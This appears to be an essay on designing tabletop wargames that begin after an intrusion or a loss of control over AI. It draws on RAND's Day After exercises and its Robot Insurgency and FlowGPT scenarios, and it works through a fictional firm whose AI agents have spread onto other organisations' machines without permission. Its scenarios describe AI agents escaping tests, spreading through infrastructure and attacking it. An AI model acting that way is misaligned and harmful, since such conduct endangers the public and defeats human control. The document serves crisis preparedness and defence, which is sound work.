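# Designing AI Threat Wargames That Start After the Intrusion

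## What an aftermath game is and where the method comes from

A wargame is a structured activity in which people make decisions in a simulated conflict or crisis and face the consequences. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) traces the modern form to Prussia in the 1820s, when two officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote rules for representing tactical manoeuvres. Armed forces have played wargames on and off ever since, and businesses, emergency services and humanitarian organisations now play them too.

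In an aftermath game, the organisers stipulate that an intruder has already got into a computer network, or that people have already lost control of an AI system, and they study what the players do next. The game leaves out the route, meaning how the intrusion came about. Instead, the organisers set a starting state, which is the set of facts that are true when play begins. They may hide some of these facts from the players.

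Leaving out the route is sometimes the wrong choice. The Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit (1942–1945) used games to study U-boat attacks on convoys. Its first series examined how a submarine would best approach at night. The games suggested, correctly, that the U-boats were moving in among the supply ships and using them as cover. An aftermath game could not have answered that question, because it would start with the submarine already inside the convoy and examine how the escort commanders respond.

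### One turn of play

Suppose a port authority wants to know at what point its managers would call the government for help in a computer emergency. That is the game's question, and every other part of the game should help answer it. The scenario, or background story, is an ordinary working week at a busy container port. The organisers, called the control team or white cell, recruit four of the port's real managers to play Blue, the side whose decisions they want to study. Two consultants in another room play Red, the adversary, here a gang of extortionists.

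The control team tells Blue that the system assigning cranes to ships stopped working at six in the morning, but not that the gang also holds a copy of the port's customs records. Both facts belong to the starting state. Blue talks for twenty minutes, then decides to run the cranes from paper lists and keep quiet. Red learns that the port is still operating and decides to publish a few of the records. The control team then releases an inject, which is a piece of information or an event that the organisers introduce during play. In this case, a journalist rings the press office to ask whose records these are.

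Somebody has to decide what follows from all this, and that job is adjudication. The control team rules that the paper lists get a third of the ships unloaded, and that the transport ministry, having seen the journalist's story, telephones at noon. The next turn starts from there. (Control teams have several ways of reaching such rulings, some much stricter than others.)

After play ends, the organisers write an after-action report, an account of what happened and what they conclude from it. Here they would record that Blue never rang the ministry, which rang Blue instead. A game's validity is the degree to which it supports a particular conclusion drawn from it. One turn with four managers supports very little about a real emergency, but it might still be reason enough for the port to write down the ministry's telephone number.

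### Wargames, tabletop exercises and their purposes

Without Red, the port game would be a tabletop exercise, which is a facilitated discussion of a scenario, often with little or no opposing play and with events that the organisers have fixed in advance. The journalist, for example, would call regardless of what Blue did.

Practitioners disagree about what counts as a wargame, and the UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that no single definition is generally accepted. The ministry's own working definition requires players whose decisions both shape events and respond to them, and it treats adversarial play as perhaps the key characteristic. RAND, an American nonprofit research institution that has designed games for some seventy years, requires interactive, rule-based problem solving with adjudicated outcomes. Thomas Schelling, the strategist and game theorist, set a stricter condition.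 A post on the blog that later carried *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* (2009) quotes him as saying that a game needs at least two separate centres of decision, neither of which knows what the other is planning. Many events that their organisers call wargames don't meet this condition.

Schelling was strict because two sides that cannot see into each other's rooms will misread signals, bluff, bargain and threaten, and a single group talking round a table cannot do any of this. A tabletop exercise can therefore show what a group of officials believes it would do and what it discovers it lacks, but it is poor evidence of whether their plan would survive an opponent trying to wreck it.

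Some gatherings billed as wargames have no clear objective or no real design, and they produce nothing of substance even when the guests are distinguished. Schechter (2020), in *Wargaming Cyber Security*, uses the field's term for them, BOGSAT, which stands for "a bunch of guys/gals sitting around a table".

Games also differ in purpose. Some are for teaching, such as the Atlantic Council's Cyber 9/12 Strategy Challenge, one of Schechter's examples, in which students develop competing policy responses to a fictional cyber incident. Others are for exploring an open question. In 2017 the US Naval War College brought in private companies to investigate when cyber attacks on critical infrastructure become a national security incident, and what government should do when that happens. One game can do both to some degree, but the UK Ministry of Defence repeats Francis McHugh's advice, from the Naval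 War College's 1966 wargaming handbook, to choose a primary objective, either giving commanders experience of making decisions or giving them information for decisions.

Testing a hypothesis takes more discipline than exploring. The organisers have to state beforehand what they expect, give every group the same starting state, change one thing between groups and compare the results. For example, half the port's teams might find the ministry's number on the wall and half might not. This is hard to do well because players make different choices even from the same starting state. In the ministry's view, a single run can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable. Repeated games with different players or starting conditions support firmer conclusions. Aftermath games make comparison somewhat easier because every team starts from the same stipulated aftermath, whereas teams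 that play through an intrusion from the beginning arrive at different aftermaths, which makes their later decisions difficult to compare.

### RAND's "Day After" exercises

That concern with comparison shaped the best-documented ancestor of today's aftermath games. In the early 1990s, RAND researchers were studying the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War for the US Air Force, and they wanted to learn which policies people in Washington would choose. Millot, Molander and Wilson, in *"The Day After..." Study* (1993), explain why they rejected other methods. A literature review would have covered only the small part of the policy community that publishes. Interviews would have taken too long. A questionnaire needed a random sample that the team could not draw, and its percentages would have suggested more precision than the team could claim. They also rejected a two-sided game between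 the United States and a new nuclear power, because each game might take a different course and because running it would distract the researchers from watching the participants.

The format they chose has three steps, each ending with a decision memo to the president. A group of 6 to 12 people plays the president's advisers, in the kind of meeting officials might hold just before a National Security Council session. On "The Day Of", the group faces a critical change in the nuclear situation. On "The Day After", somebody has used nuclear weapons in that crisis. "The Day Before" then goes back to months or years before the crisis, and the group considers which policies the United States could adopt now to make such a sequence less likely or less damaging.

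The name is a little misleading, since the aftermath is only the middle of the game. *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* identifies the return to the present as the feature that separates the method from other crisis exercises, and calls the result "prospective hindsight". It compares the method to the psychologist Gary Klein's pre-mortem, in which people who have nearly finished a plan imagine that a year has passed and the plan has been a disaster, then write down what went wrong.

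RAND ran four series on this pattern, with these scenarios: the loss of central control over the Soviet arsenal, a nuclear-armed opponent in the Middle East, a nuclear attack on South Korea, and a nuclear conflict in South Asia. 239 people took part in at least one series, including congressional staff, military officers, defence consultants and journalists. Most leaned towards staying out in the Soviet and South Asian scenarios, where they saw no immediate threat to vital American interests. In the other two, the dominant view was that the United States should engage militarily, preferably without nuclear weapons.

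Millot and colleagues wrote that they "cannot and do not claim that our findings have statistical relevance", though they believed they had found the main schools of thought in Washington. That seems about right for a hand-picked sample of this size. They also report that many participants, after hours spent on nuclear use, concluded that policy should concentrate on prevention. The third step had asked participants to think about prevention, which may have influenced that conclusion.

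In 1995 RAND reused the format to help the Defense Department with a newer worry, attacks on the information systems that the country and its armed forces depended on. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes how the team considered four scenarios and chose one in which Iran threatens Saudi Arabia around the year 2000. The closest alternative was a Chinese move against Taiwan. The team chose the Gulf largely for practical reasons. Senior participants knew the region, the designers could build on an exercise they had already tested, and nuclear weapons would dominate the discussion less. The designers then added failures of information and communication systems in the United States and elsewhere, increasing them from one version of the exercise to the next while reducing the conventional fighting. More than 170 people took part between February and June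 1995, with four-star officers and chief executives in the later sessions.

In the great majority of groups, participants came to see the threat as graver as the exercise went on. Molander and colleagues report the same change in themselves and attribute it to time spent on the subject. Another possible explanation is the scenario's design, since they acknowledge deliberately packing high-end versions of the threats they came across into one short period. Spending a day in such a scenario may well leave a group more worried, whether or not the threat warrants it.

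The team's companion brief, *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (1996), describes the exercise's recommendations as a set of initiatives to make such a crisis less likely or, failing that, to limit its consequences. One was to explore a "minimum essential information infrastructure", the smallest mixture of systems, procedures, laws and tax incentives that would keep the nation functioning under a sophisticated attack. Participants found the idea very attractive, but the organisers had put it into the exercise as a possible initiative. An after-action report should distinguish ideas that participants endorsed from ideas they came up with unprompted, because endorsement is weaker evidence.

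A RAND brochure credits the "Day After" method with helping to revive interest in gaming after the Cold War. The revival seems to have been uneven, since the UK Ministry of Defence was still lamenting in 2017 that British forces had largely lost the habit. RAND has since adapted the method to AI crises, though only some of the AI sessions keep the step in which players return to the present. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) refers readers to chapter 12 of *New Challenges, New Tools for Defense Decisionmaking*, a 2003 RAND volume edited by Stuart Johnson, Martin Libicki and Gregory Treverton, for a longer account of the method.

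### White-carding

The organisers of the nuclear exercises declared that a regional power had built and delivered a bomb, so no team had to work out how. Exercise designers call this white-carding, which means declaring that an effect has occurred without simulating how anybody achieved it. In its simplest form, a member of the control team hands a player a card with the effect written on it. The control team can do this at any point in a game. In the port game, it white-carded both the crane system failure and the theft of the customs records. In an aftermath game, by definition, it white-cards the event that starts the game.

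The most obvious reason to start after the intrusion is to save time. The AI sessions that Smith and colleagues describe last two hours and require no preparation, which is how RAND gets busy officials to attend. Spending an hour on the break-in would take up half the session.

Secrecy is another reason to start after the intrusion. A convincing simulated intrusion needs true details about real networks, and Schechter points out that this information is spread across many public and private owners. Few of them would want to describe their weak points to a mixed audience. The 1993 series of exercises included both reporters and intelligence officials. Such a group can freely discuss a stipulated effect but could hardly be briefed on the method behind it. These details also go out of date, since a routine software update can invalidate what the designers assumed about a target.

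White-carding also suits the players, because the people who would make the major decisions in a crisis seldom understand the technical details. Molander and colleagues note that many participants in the 1995 exercises had only modest experience of the subject. White-carding lets players start with the decisions they would make in real life, with technical experts beside them to answer questions.

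The main reason for skipping the intrusion, though, is the question the game is meant to answer. For Schechter, cyber wargames are about human decisions, and a good design represents the elements of cyberspace that the objective requires "and little else". Events in which specialists attack and defend real systems at a keyboard, such as NATO's Locked Shields, are useful, but Schechter does not count them as wargames. If the port authority wants to know when its managers call the ministry, knowing how the gang got in doesn't help answer that. Skipping the intrusion becomes misleading when the way in would have limited what the intruder could do next, or would have left clues that Blue could have used.

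### A case to design for

Penhallow Systems is a fictional company that rents out AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks for customers with little supervision. Its board wants a game about an incident it has imagined. On a Tuesday morning, a hosting firm that has never done business with Penhallow calls to say that some of Penhallow's agents are running on its machines. By ten o'clock, a university has reported the same thing. Neither organisation gave permission. The agents are active, but nobody at Penhallow knows how many there are, what they are working towards, or whether a person is directing them. Blue will be the company's crisis group: the chief executive, the head of security, a lawyer and the head of communications. The board wants to know whom the group would tell, in what order, and when it would switch off a service that paying customers rely on. The game will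 leave out the route, which is how the agents got onto those machines. The designers still have to settle nearly everything else, starting with what is true at ten o'clock and how much of it Blue knows.

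## AI aftermath exercises run in 2025 and 2026

Most of the AI aftermath games with published results come from RAND. Its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI runs Infinite Potential, a series about crises on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). One common definition of AGI is AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. Rich Girven of RAND wrote in October 2025 that the team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, using more than 1,400 hours of players' time. On its *"Day After" AGI Games* page, RAND now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

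Many of these sessions contain no intrusion. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a crisis given to six groups, in which China sets out to build AGI within 12 months and an American company then claims to have built it. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) brings together another 26 games, which concern economic disruption. Girven also listed a scenario titled Cyber Surprise among those due for an after-action report.

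### Robot Insurgency

The closest published match to Penhallow's imagined incident is Robot Insurgency, which Smith and colleagues ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. They expected the United States to make most of its AGI policy in reaction to crises, because the effects of AGI are too uncertain to settle much in advance. So they put players in a simulated crisis and recorded which questions they had to answer before deciding anything, which capabilities they wished they had, and which plans they wished already existed.

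The players form the Principals Committee, a cabinet-level meeting of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Each player represents a department but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has run it. In the first turn, they learn that a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. The attack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. According to an intelligence assessment, similar attacks have occurred around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The group questions an expert briefer, discusses options that its fictional staff have prepared, and agrees on advice for the president.

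The second turn takes place a week later. The briefer confirms that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have since spread through machinery worldwide and begun to take over factories. Nobody knows their motives, and they do not communicate. The group advises the president again, and the facilitator then asks it to reconsider its first answers.

The organisers wrote the second turn in advance, so the agents spread whatever the players decide in the first, and nobody plays the agents. Robot Insurgency is therefore a tabletop exercise. (Some organisers do supply an opponent. In July 2026 the Washington think tank behind CSIS's *Red Kraken* had an AI agent play Beijing against a bipartisan group from two congressional committees.)

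The crisis is set 12 to 18 months after the session, in a world otherwise like the players' own, with the same politics and much the same weaknesses in its computer systems. The two-hour exercise therefore doesn't need a long briefing about the future. The setting also ties the results to spring 2025, because the players were judging what the American government could do at that time.

The four groups differed a good deal:

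| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

The fourth group consisted entirely of current and former officials, while nine of the twelve players in the third were junior analysts. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts, so most of the imaginary president's advisers did not come from the kind of job they were playing. RAND looked first for officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then for others interested in it. These officials may have taken the threat more seriously than their colleagues would have.

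Smith and colleagues usually state how many runs raised a point but not which ones, so a reader cannot tell whether the principals and the junior analysts disagreed. The organisers also changed the scenario slightly between runs. Still, a point that came up in all four runs deserves some weight, because it came up both in a room full of officials and in a room of mostly junior analysts.

### What the players asked for

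In every run, the players debated who was behind the attack, because their advice depended on the answer. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading. Several players across the runs concluded that the government should invest in attributing AI-enabled attacks quickly, and wanted a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

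All four groups wanted to switch off machines that the attacker might control, but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which machines were most at risk or how to reach the companies that had built and installed them, some of which would be abroad. To decide which infrastructure to unplug, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which was not detailed enough. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, since a compromised system might not respond to a command to stop. When two of the groups later considered putting such switches into a wide range of connected products, they worried about security and civil rights.

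In the second turn, every group said it would need China's cooperation, and players wanted both governments to set up a back channel to Beijing and get used to using it before any crisis. Every group also recommended large-scale coordination with companies, allies and civil society. Only one group pointed out that agents this widespread had probably compromised the telecommunications needed for that coordination, and it asked for a separate, trusted means of communication. Its point undermines much of what the other three groups recommended, so the number of groups that raised an idea is a poor guide to how much the idea matters.

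Every group also wanted to counterattack the agents, but none knew how. Suggestions ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players said they would act more aggressively if they were unsure whether more attacks were coming. Two groups discussed the public and disagreed about whether the government should encourage citizens to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Some thought the emergency might justify it, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

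Players asked for only some of the items on RAND's list. The notetakers also recorded needs that a discussion seemed to imply, and RAND's analysts then decided which issues had mattered most. When two groups worried about panic, for example, the analysts inferred a need to track the public's mood. That inference may be fair, but an official who reads the whole list as requests from experienced policymakers will overrate parts of it.

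### A finding that the scenario built in

In Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues' leading conclusion is that attribution "emerged as a key analytical need". To a large extent the scenario produced this finding. The organisers withheld the attacker's identity and invited the players to consider who was responsible, which any group presented with 26 deaths and no culprit would have asked anyway.

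The same is true of other items on the list. In RAND's outline of the first turn, the American government is already considering a shutdown of digital systems and military options to deter suspected states. Players then included targeted shutdown and deterrence options among the capabilities they wanted. This also happened with the minimum essential infrastructure in RAND's 1995 exercises.

The finding may still be true, since attackers do hide and a government under attack may well have to act before it knows who is responsible. But Robot Insurgency could hardly have produced any other answer, because its players had no way to know who had attacked them. A useful check on any claimed finding is whether the session could have come out differently from the same starting state. The players could have reported that the attacker's identity made no difference, at least for the first few days,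 and that they would do the same things whoever was responsible. They said instead that it made a great difference. That is a real result, though it concerns the opinions of 50 people who mostly work on American security policy.

The runs also produced details that the organisers had not obviously written in. The most useful is that the responses conflict mainly over China, which the players would treat as an enemy under one explanation of the attack and as a necessary partner under the other two. A government that guesses wrong in the first week may therefore antagonise the country whose help it needs most. This is a reason to set up the back channel early, even if attribution never gets any faster.

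The players also looked for "no-regret" responses, their term for measures they could take regardless of who was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. This is probably the most practical part of the report for planners, because it lists things they can do during the investigation.

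"No-regret" is too strong a name for these emergency measures, however. The players established that the measures suit several attackers, but they also said the measures would have serious side effects on society and the economy that they could not estimate. Isolating a data centre might be the right response to China, terrorists and rogue agents alike and still do a lot of damage if the data centre turns out to be clean, or if a hospital depends on it.

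The same people decide in both turns, but they know who the attacker is only in the second. By then the agents have also spread around the world and started taking over factories, so any of these developments could explain a change in the group's advice.

To learn which capabilities would help most, Smith and colleagues at RAND may give players in future runs the ability to analyse and attribute the attack rapidly, or change the scenario to reflect earlier investment in protecting infrastructure. They are also considering giving players finished plans to criticise. The original runs could not show which capabilities would help most because players listed what they wanted without having to choose between options. If a group with rapid attribution still cannot decide which machines to shut down, attribution was not its main problem. Some of the demand for attribution came from fear of another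 attack if players care less about who was responsible once their infrastructure is well protected.

A think-tank report republished on The Republic of Agora (2025) illustrates how hard it is to change only one thing between groups. In its exercise, senior experts acted as a mock Principals Committee responding to a massive cyberattack by Russia, China or Iran. The scenarios varied in the certainty of attribution, the level of destruction and the international situation. If one group reacted more forcefully than another, the design could not show whether confidence about the attacker was the reason.

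### Viral Uplift

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen, et al., 2026) reports on RAND's largest published exercise on a single scenario, which involved 119 senior officials, analysts and subject specialists over ten sessions. When the scenario starts, someone has accidentally released a virus generated with AI, a pandemic has followed, and several states and other groups are racing to acquire similar weapons.

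In forming their advice, the players debated whether AI merely makes existing biological threats worse or changes their nature, and whether governments should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people and states likely to misuse them. They also had to decide when to escalate and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. They considered better biological surveillance and early warning the most important capability to build.

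That priority deserves some of the same suspicion as the finding about attribution, because a scenario that begins with a pandemic makes early detection look valuable. Had the exercise begun with the discovery of an unreleased weapon, players might well have ranked intelligence work first, which was also on their list. The debate about models and threat actors is more useful to a planner because the scenario gave players material for both positions. It included an accident, which deterrence does little to prevent, and a deliberate race for weapons, which deterrence might slow.

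### FlowGPT in Germany, the Netherlands and France

Three European exercises used the Day After format with officials outside the United States. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercises, which RAND Europe developed with the UK government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. The scenario concerns FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model whose developer the government has publicly backed and funded. Criminals are now using FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks.

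In the second turn, a competitor appears with an equally capable model that has few safeguards. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. In the first turn, the cabinet can put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, which depends on public support. The new model removes that leverage, so any plan that relied on the company's cooperation stops working. This change reveals much more about the first plan than larger attacks would have.

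The officials debated at length whether they were facing a national crisis or a worse version of a routine problem, and concluded that governments should agree on thresholds beforehand. Robot Insurgency reports no such debate, presumably because 26 deaths and an attack on the water supply left no doubt that there was a crisis. The starting state should be ambiguous if organisers want to learn when officials would recognise an emergency, and unambiguous if they want to study what officials do next.

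This finding passes the check better than the attribution finding, since the officials could have agreed within minutes that they had a crisis. They also learned that acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical systems were, so they could not decide what to protect first. Officials found specific advice to the organisations most at risk more useful than general warnings or silence. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, possibly with adversaries.

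Another complaint was that the government had to rely on the developer's own account of what FlowGPT could do. The scenario again explains much of this complaint, because it gave the cabinet no independent way to check. But players in Robot Insurgency also wanted the government to be able to analyse AI models quickly, and Predd and colleagues found that players in Two Moonshots, which involves no attack, wanted it to be able to judge technical claims about AI. Because the need appeared in three such different crises, it probably does not depend on the details of any one of them. It may still depend on the format, since players in all three exercises had to make decisions about technology they could not examine.

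### The companies' own exercises

In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Maria Curi of Axios reported in October 2026 that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were also privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. The executives reportedly thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Such an attack might begin with a swarm of agents escaping from a company's internal tests, or with somebody misusing a model already available. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

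OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios, which it said "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

The decisions under study seem to be largely political. The planners assume that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, will try to shut AI down quickly and will run into obstacles, including open-weight models that people have already downloaded and an economy that depends on building AI infrastructure. Curi writes that the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that politicians turn to after a disaster. Her article is good evidence that the exercises exist, but it does not give the number of players, the rules or any results, and it does not show what a company would do in a real disaster.

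In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) objects that cybersecurity policy has followed this script for thirty years. In Lawson's account, scenario writers treat a catastrophe as inevitable and assume that the public will panic. They expect Washington to act only after the catastrophe, unless fear of the scenario prompts it to act sooner. Journalists then report the scenario as though it were evidence of the threat. Lawson accepts that contingency planning is worthwhile and that some political scientists have made wargaming more rigorous, but argues that a company's exercises can also serve as marketing to Congress.

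One of Lawson's examples is a 1996 RAND exercise in which Iran launches devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson notes that in the actual war with Iran, cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of the Iranian responses. This is a bit unfair as a criticism of RAND, because a scenario is not a forecast, and Girven describes the aim of the current series as "not prediction but preparedness". The criticism applies much better to anyone who cites a scenario as evidence that a danger is real. An exercise that assumes a catastrophe cannot show that one is likely. Similarly, an exercise that withholds the attacker's identity cannot show whether the players would know it in a real attack.

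In RAND's own summaries, it is sometimes easy to mistake a game's premise for a finding. Sytsma reports that players in nearly all 26 economic games warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers far too quickly for existing safety nets. But those games began from scenarios in which advanced AI causes profound economic disruption, so the warnings largely repeat what the organisers had told the players. The players' ideas about what governments should prepare may still be very useful.

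For comparison, Curi mentions one real case, in which a hacker allegedly used AI tools to steal data on tens of thousands of customers from South Korean banks. That is serious and shows how much one person can do, but it is much less severe than a country being without power or water.

### The G7's planned financial exercises

Governments are planning their own exercises for the financial system. On 16 October 2026, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that the G7 countries intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, though officials had not set a date. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) warns that AI can shorten the time between finding a weakness and exploiting it, and that banks that share suppliers can all suffer from a single incident. The G7's Cyber Expert Group had already completed a simulation of a large cyberattack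 across member countries in May.

Accounts differ on how firmly the G7 has committed to joint exercises. Colliander (2026), in *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*, reports that finance ministers and central bank governors decided to hold them, and Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, also reports that the ministers approved them. In the passage of the official communiqué quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*, the ministers and governors say only that they discussed how advanced AI models affect cyber risk in finance and how to strengthen their collective preparedness.

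The accounts also differ about the purpose, which matters more for the design. Colliander writes that the exercises will test how well the financial system copes with AI-driven attacks. An aftermath game suits that purpose, since it could begin with payments already failing in three countries and examine which central bank calls which. Radiocor, citing the Financial Times, describes exercises to assess how dangerous advanced AI agents are. Measuring that requires testing what the agents can do to a bank's systems, because in a discussion among officials the organisers decide how dangerous the agents are.

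Sellers observes that the planned scenarios look much like the cyber catastrophes insurers have modelled for years. Those models could help the organisers choose plausible losses to assume. Inspections could also help, such as the one Colliander describes in Sweden, where the financial regulator has begun to review more closely how banks and insurers protect themselves.

### Checking Penhallow's first draft

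Penhallow's designers have a problem similar to RAND's. In their first draft, nobody at the company knows at ten o'clock whether a person is directing the agents. The crisis group will certainly ask, and the after-action report will then recommend better ways of finding out, which the board could have been told without holding a game.

Given the starting state, the group will almost certainly want to know how many agents there are and who, if anyone, controls them. The designers write this down before going further, then list the decisions that could go either way. The chief executive might switch off the paid service before getting an answer, or wait for one. The lawyer might want to delay calling the university until the company knows more, and the head of communications might object. The observers will record these decisions because the board asked about them.

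The designers also prepare two versions of the exercise. In one, the head of security tells the group at ten o'clock that no person is directing the agents. In the other, the group does not find out all morning whether anyone is directing them. Everything else is the same, including the hosting firm's call and the number of customers who would lose service. With one session of each version, a difference in the results could easily come from who was in the room. But if both groups switch the service off at about eleven, for much the same reasons, the board has some grounds to think the decision does not need to wait for the investigation.

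## Setting the starting conditions without modelling the intrusion

Penhallow's designers have decided to leave out how the agents got onto other organisations' machines. Some of the outcomes they want to study may depend on how the agents got in, so the designers should now check that they can leave it out.

### Checking whether the route matters

A game can skip the intrusion if a control team that already knows the starting state would make the same predictions after learning the route. In the notation of probability:

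P(outcome | state, route) = P(outcome | state)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the chance of an outcome given both the starting state and the route, and the right side is its chance given the starting state alone. The route may still matter a great deal, but only through facts that the designers have written into the starting state. Similarly, a locksmith replacing the locks after a burglary needs to know which keys are missing, but not whether the burglar found them in a coat or a drawer.

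The two sides only have to match for outcomes that bear on the game's question and for moves that Blue might plausibly make. Even so, a short starting state can easily fail the test. Suppose Penhallow asks the hosting firm to disconnect the affected machines from the internet, and the move succeeds if no agents are active there by evening. It would succeed 80% of the time if the intrusion route left the agents dependent on Penhallow's own computers, but only 30% of the time if the route let them carry everything they need with them. The draft specifies neither the route nor what the agents depend on, so somebody has to rule on the outcome without knowing which rate applies.

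An adjudicator who pictures dependent agents will probably rule that the disconnection worked, while one who pictures self-sufficient agents will probably rule that it failed. Neither is likely to notice that they made a choice. If they oversee different groups, whoever writes the after-action report may attribute the different outcomes to the players rather than the adjudicators.

A more careful control team might give the two possibilities equal weight and average them to get 55% (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30%). This at least makes the assumption explicit, but the equal weights are a guess, and three-to-one odds in favour of dependent agents would give 67.5%. The average also stops being correct once Blue has made an attempt. If disconnection fails at the hosting firm, that is evidence that the agents are self-sufficient. The chance that they are dependent drops from 50% to about 22% (0.10 ÷ 0.45),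 and the chance that disconnecting machines will work at the university drops from 55% to about 41%. If the control team rolls dice against 55% every time, Blue can't learn from its first attempt, and that kind of learning is a large part of managing a crisis.

The remedy is to find the fact that makes the routes differ and add it to the starting state. Once the starting state includes what the agents depend on, the chance is either 80% or 30%, and nobody needs to know how the agents got out.

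The designers can find such facts by showing the draft to three or four specialists. Each specialist privately imagines an intrusion route that fits the draft, and all of them rule on the same dozen moves. Where their rulings differ, they explain why, and the explanation should contain the missing fact. If they cannot explain the difference without describing the intrusion, the designers have to model the intrusion or change the question.

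Some of the missing facts will have nothing to do with computers. Penhallow's lawyer would give different advice if an employee had let the agents out against company rules, so the starting state also needs a line on whether that happened.

### Questions that suit an aftermath game

Questions about authority suit the format best. Who may order a shutdown, and whether that person will do it, depcases mostly on rules, temperament and the information available at the time. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. An incident of debatable seriousness, like the one in the FlowGPT exercises, can show where a particular group would set the threshold. Questions about communication also suit the format, because Penhallow can ring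 the university without knowing how the agents got there.

Shutdown and recovery need more care. An aftermath game is a good way to study whether Blue will switch something off, but whether the shutdown works depends on what the adversary needs to keep going. Restoring a system also achieves little if the way in is still open. The designers can handle both problems by stipulating whether a shutdown would work and whether the way in has been closed.

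The format does not suit questions about detection, prevention or the likelihood of a breach. Penhallow's game begins with a phone call from somebody who has already noticed the agents, so it cannot show whether Penhallow would have noticed them. Prevention requires a list of possible ways in. The US Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) describes a better method for finding them, in which one team plans a military mission, another proposes attacks on the systems the mission relies on, and analysts then rate how likely and how damaging each attack is. The results include demonstrated ways of exploiting a weakness, which an aftermath game leaves out. An aftermath game also cannot estimate the likelihood of a breach, because it always starts after one has happened.

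In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) similarly sets detection and verification aside, arguing that a response should still work when both are poor. This is mostly right, though Gruetzemacher concedes in a footnote that some incidents may move faster than people can decide, and may be detected too late for certain kinds of containment. Because late detection affects the response, the starting state has to include how long the adversary has been active.

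### The fields of a starting state

In *Wargame Pathologies*, Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) catalogue the ways professional wargames fail to meet their objectives. They write that a scenario should describe the starting state, including the political situation, its limits and the parties' intentions, and should give the players' goals, resources and chain of command. They had large naval games in mind. For an AI incident, eight fields cover most of what players and adjudicators will need.

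The first is what the adversary can reach. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish an AI system's affordances (the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world) from its permissions (what people have authorised it to do with them). The distinction helps designers be specific. An agent might have access to a company's payment system without being able to approve a payment. If the scenario says only that "the agents are in the finance department", the adjudicator has to guess what they can do there.

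The designers should next specify what would remove that access. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system operating worldwide would depend on: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power. Cutting these off contains the system without eliminating it. If people restore them too early, the incident starts again, perhaps from dormant copies elsewhere. The designers should therefore write down both what stops the adversary and what prevents it from resuming.

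Each piece of information Blue has needs a source and a degree of confidence, because a crisis group will treat a rumour and a confirmed report differently. Weuve and colleagues warn against giving players too little information to make the kind of decision they would make in real life, or more than any real official would have.

Elapsed time involves two clocks, one running since the adversary became active and another since Blue found out. The next three fields are the harm so far, the state of any backups and the legal authority to act, including authority over machines that belong to other people. The last is what the adversary still has in reserve. Curry (2026), in *Playing the Future*, compares an attacker's capabilities to a hand of cards that loses value during a conflict, since defenders change passwords, repair weaknesses and find hidden software once they are on alert. A starting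 state set three days into a crisis should leave the adversary with fewer options than one set in the first hour. (The adversary's goals go in a separate brief for Red.)

Here is the sheet for Penhallow at ten o'clock on Tuesday. It has a separate row for who is directing the agents, because that is where the two versions of the game differ.

| Field | Public: what Blue reads | Hidden from Blue |
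|---|---|---|
| What the agents can reach | Machines at a hosting firm and a university, where they are using computing power. | Also machines at a payroll company, which has not noticed. The agents tried a fourth organisation and failed. They cannot read anybody's personal data. |
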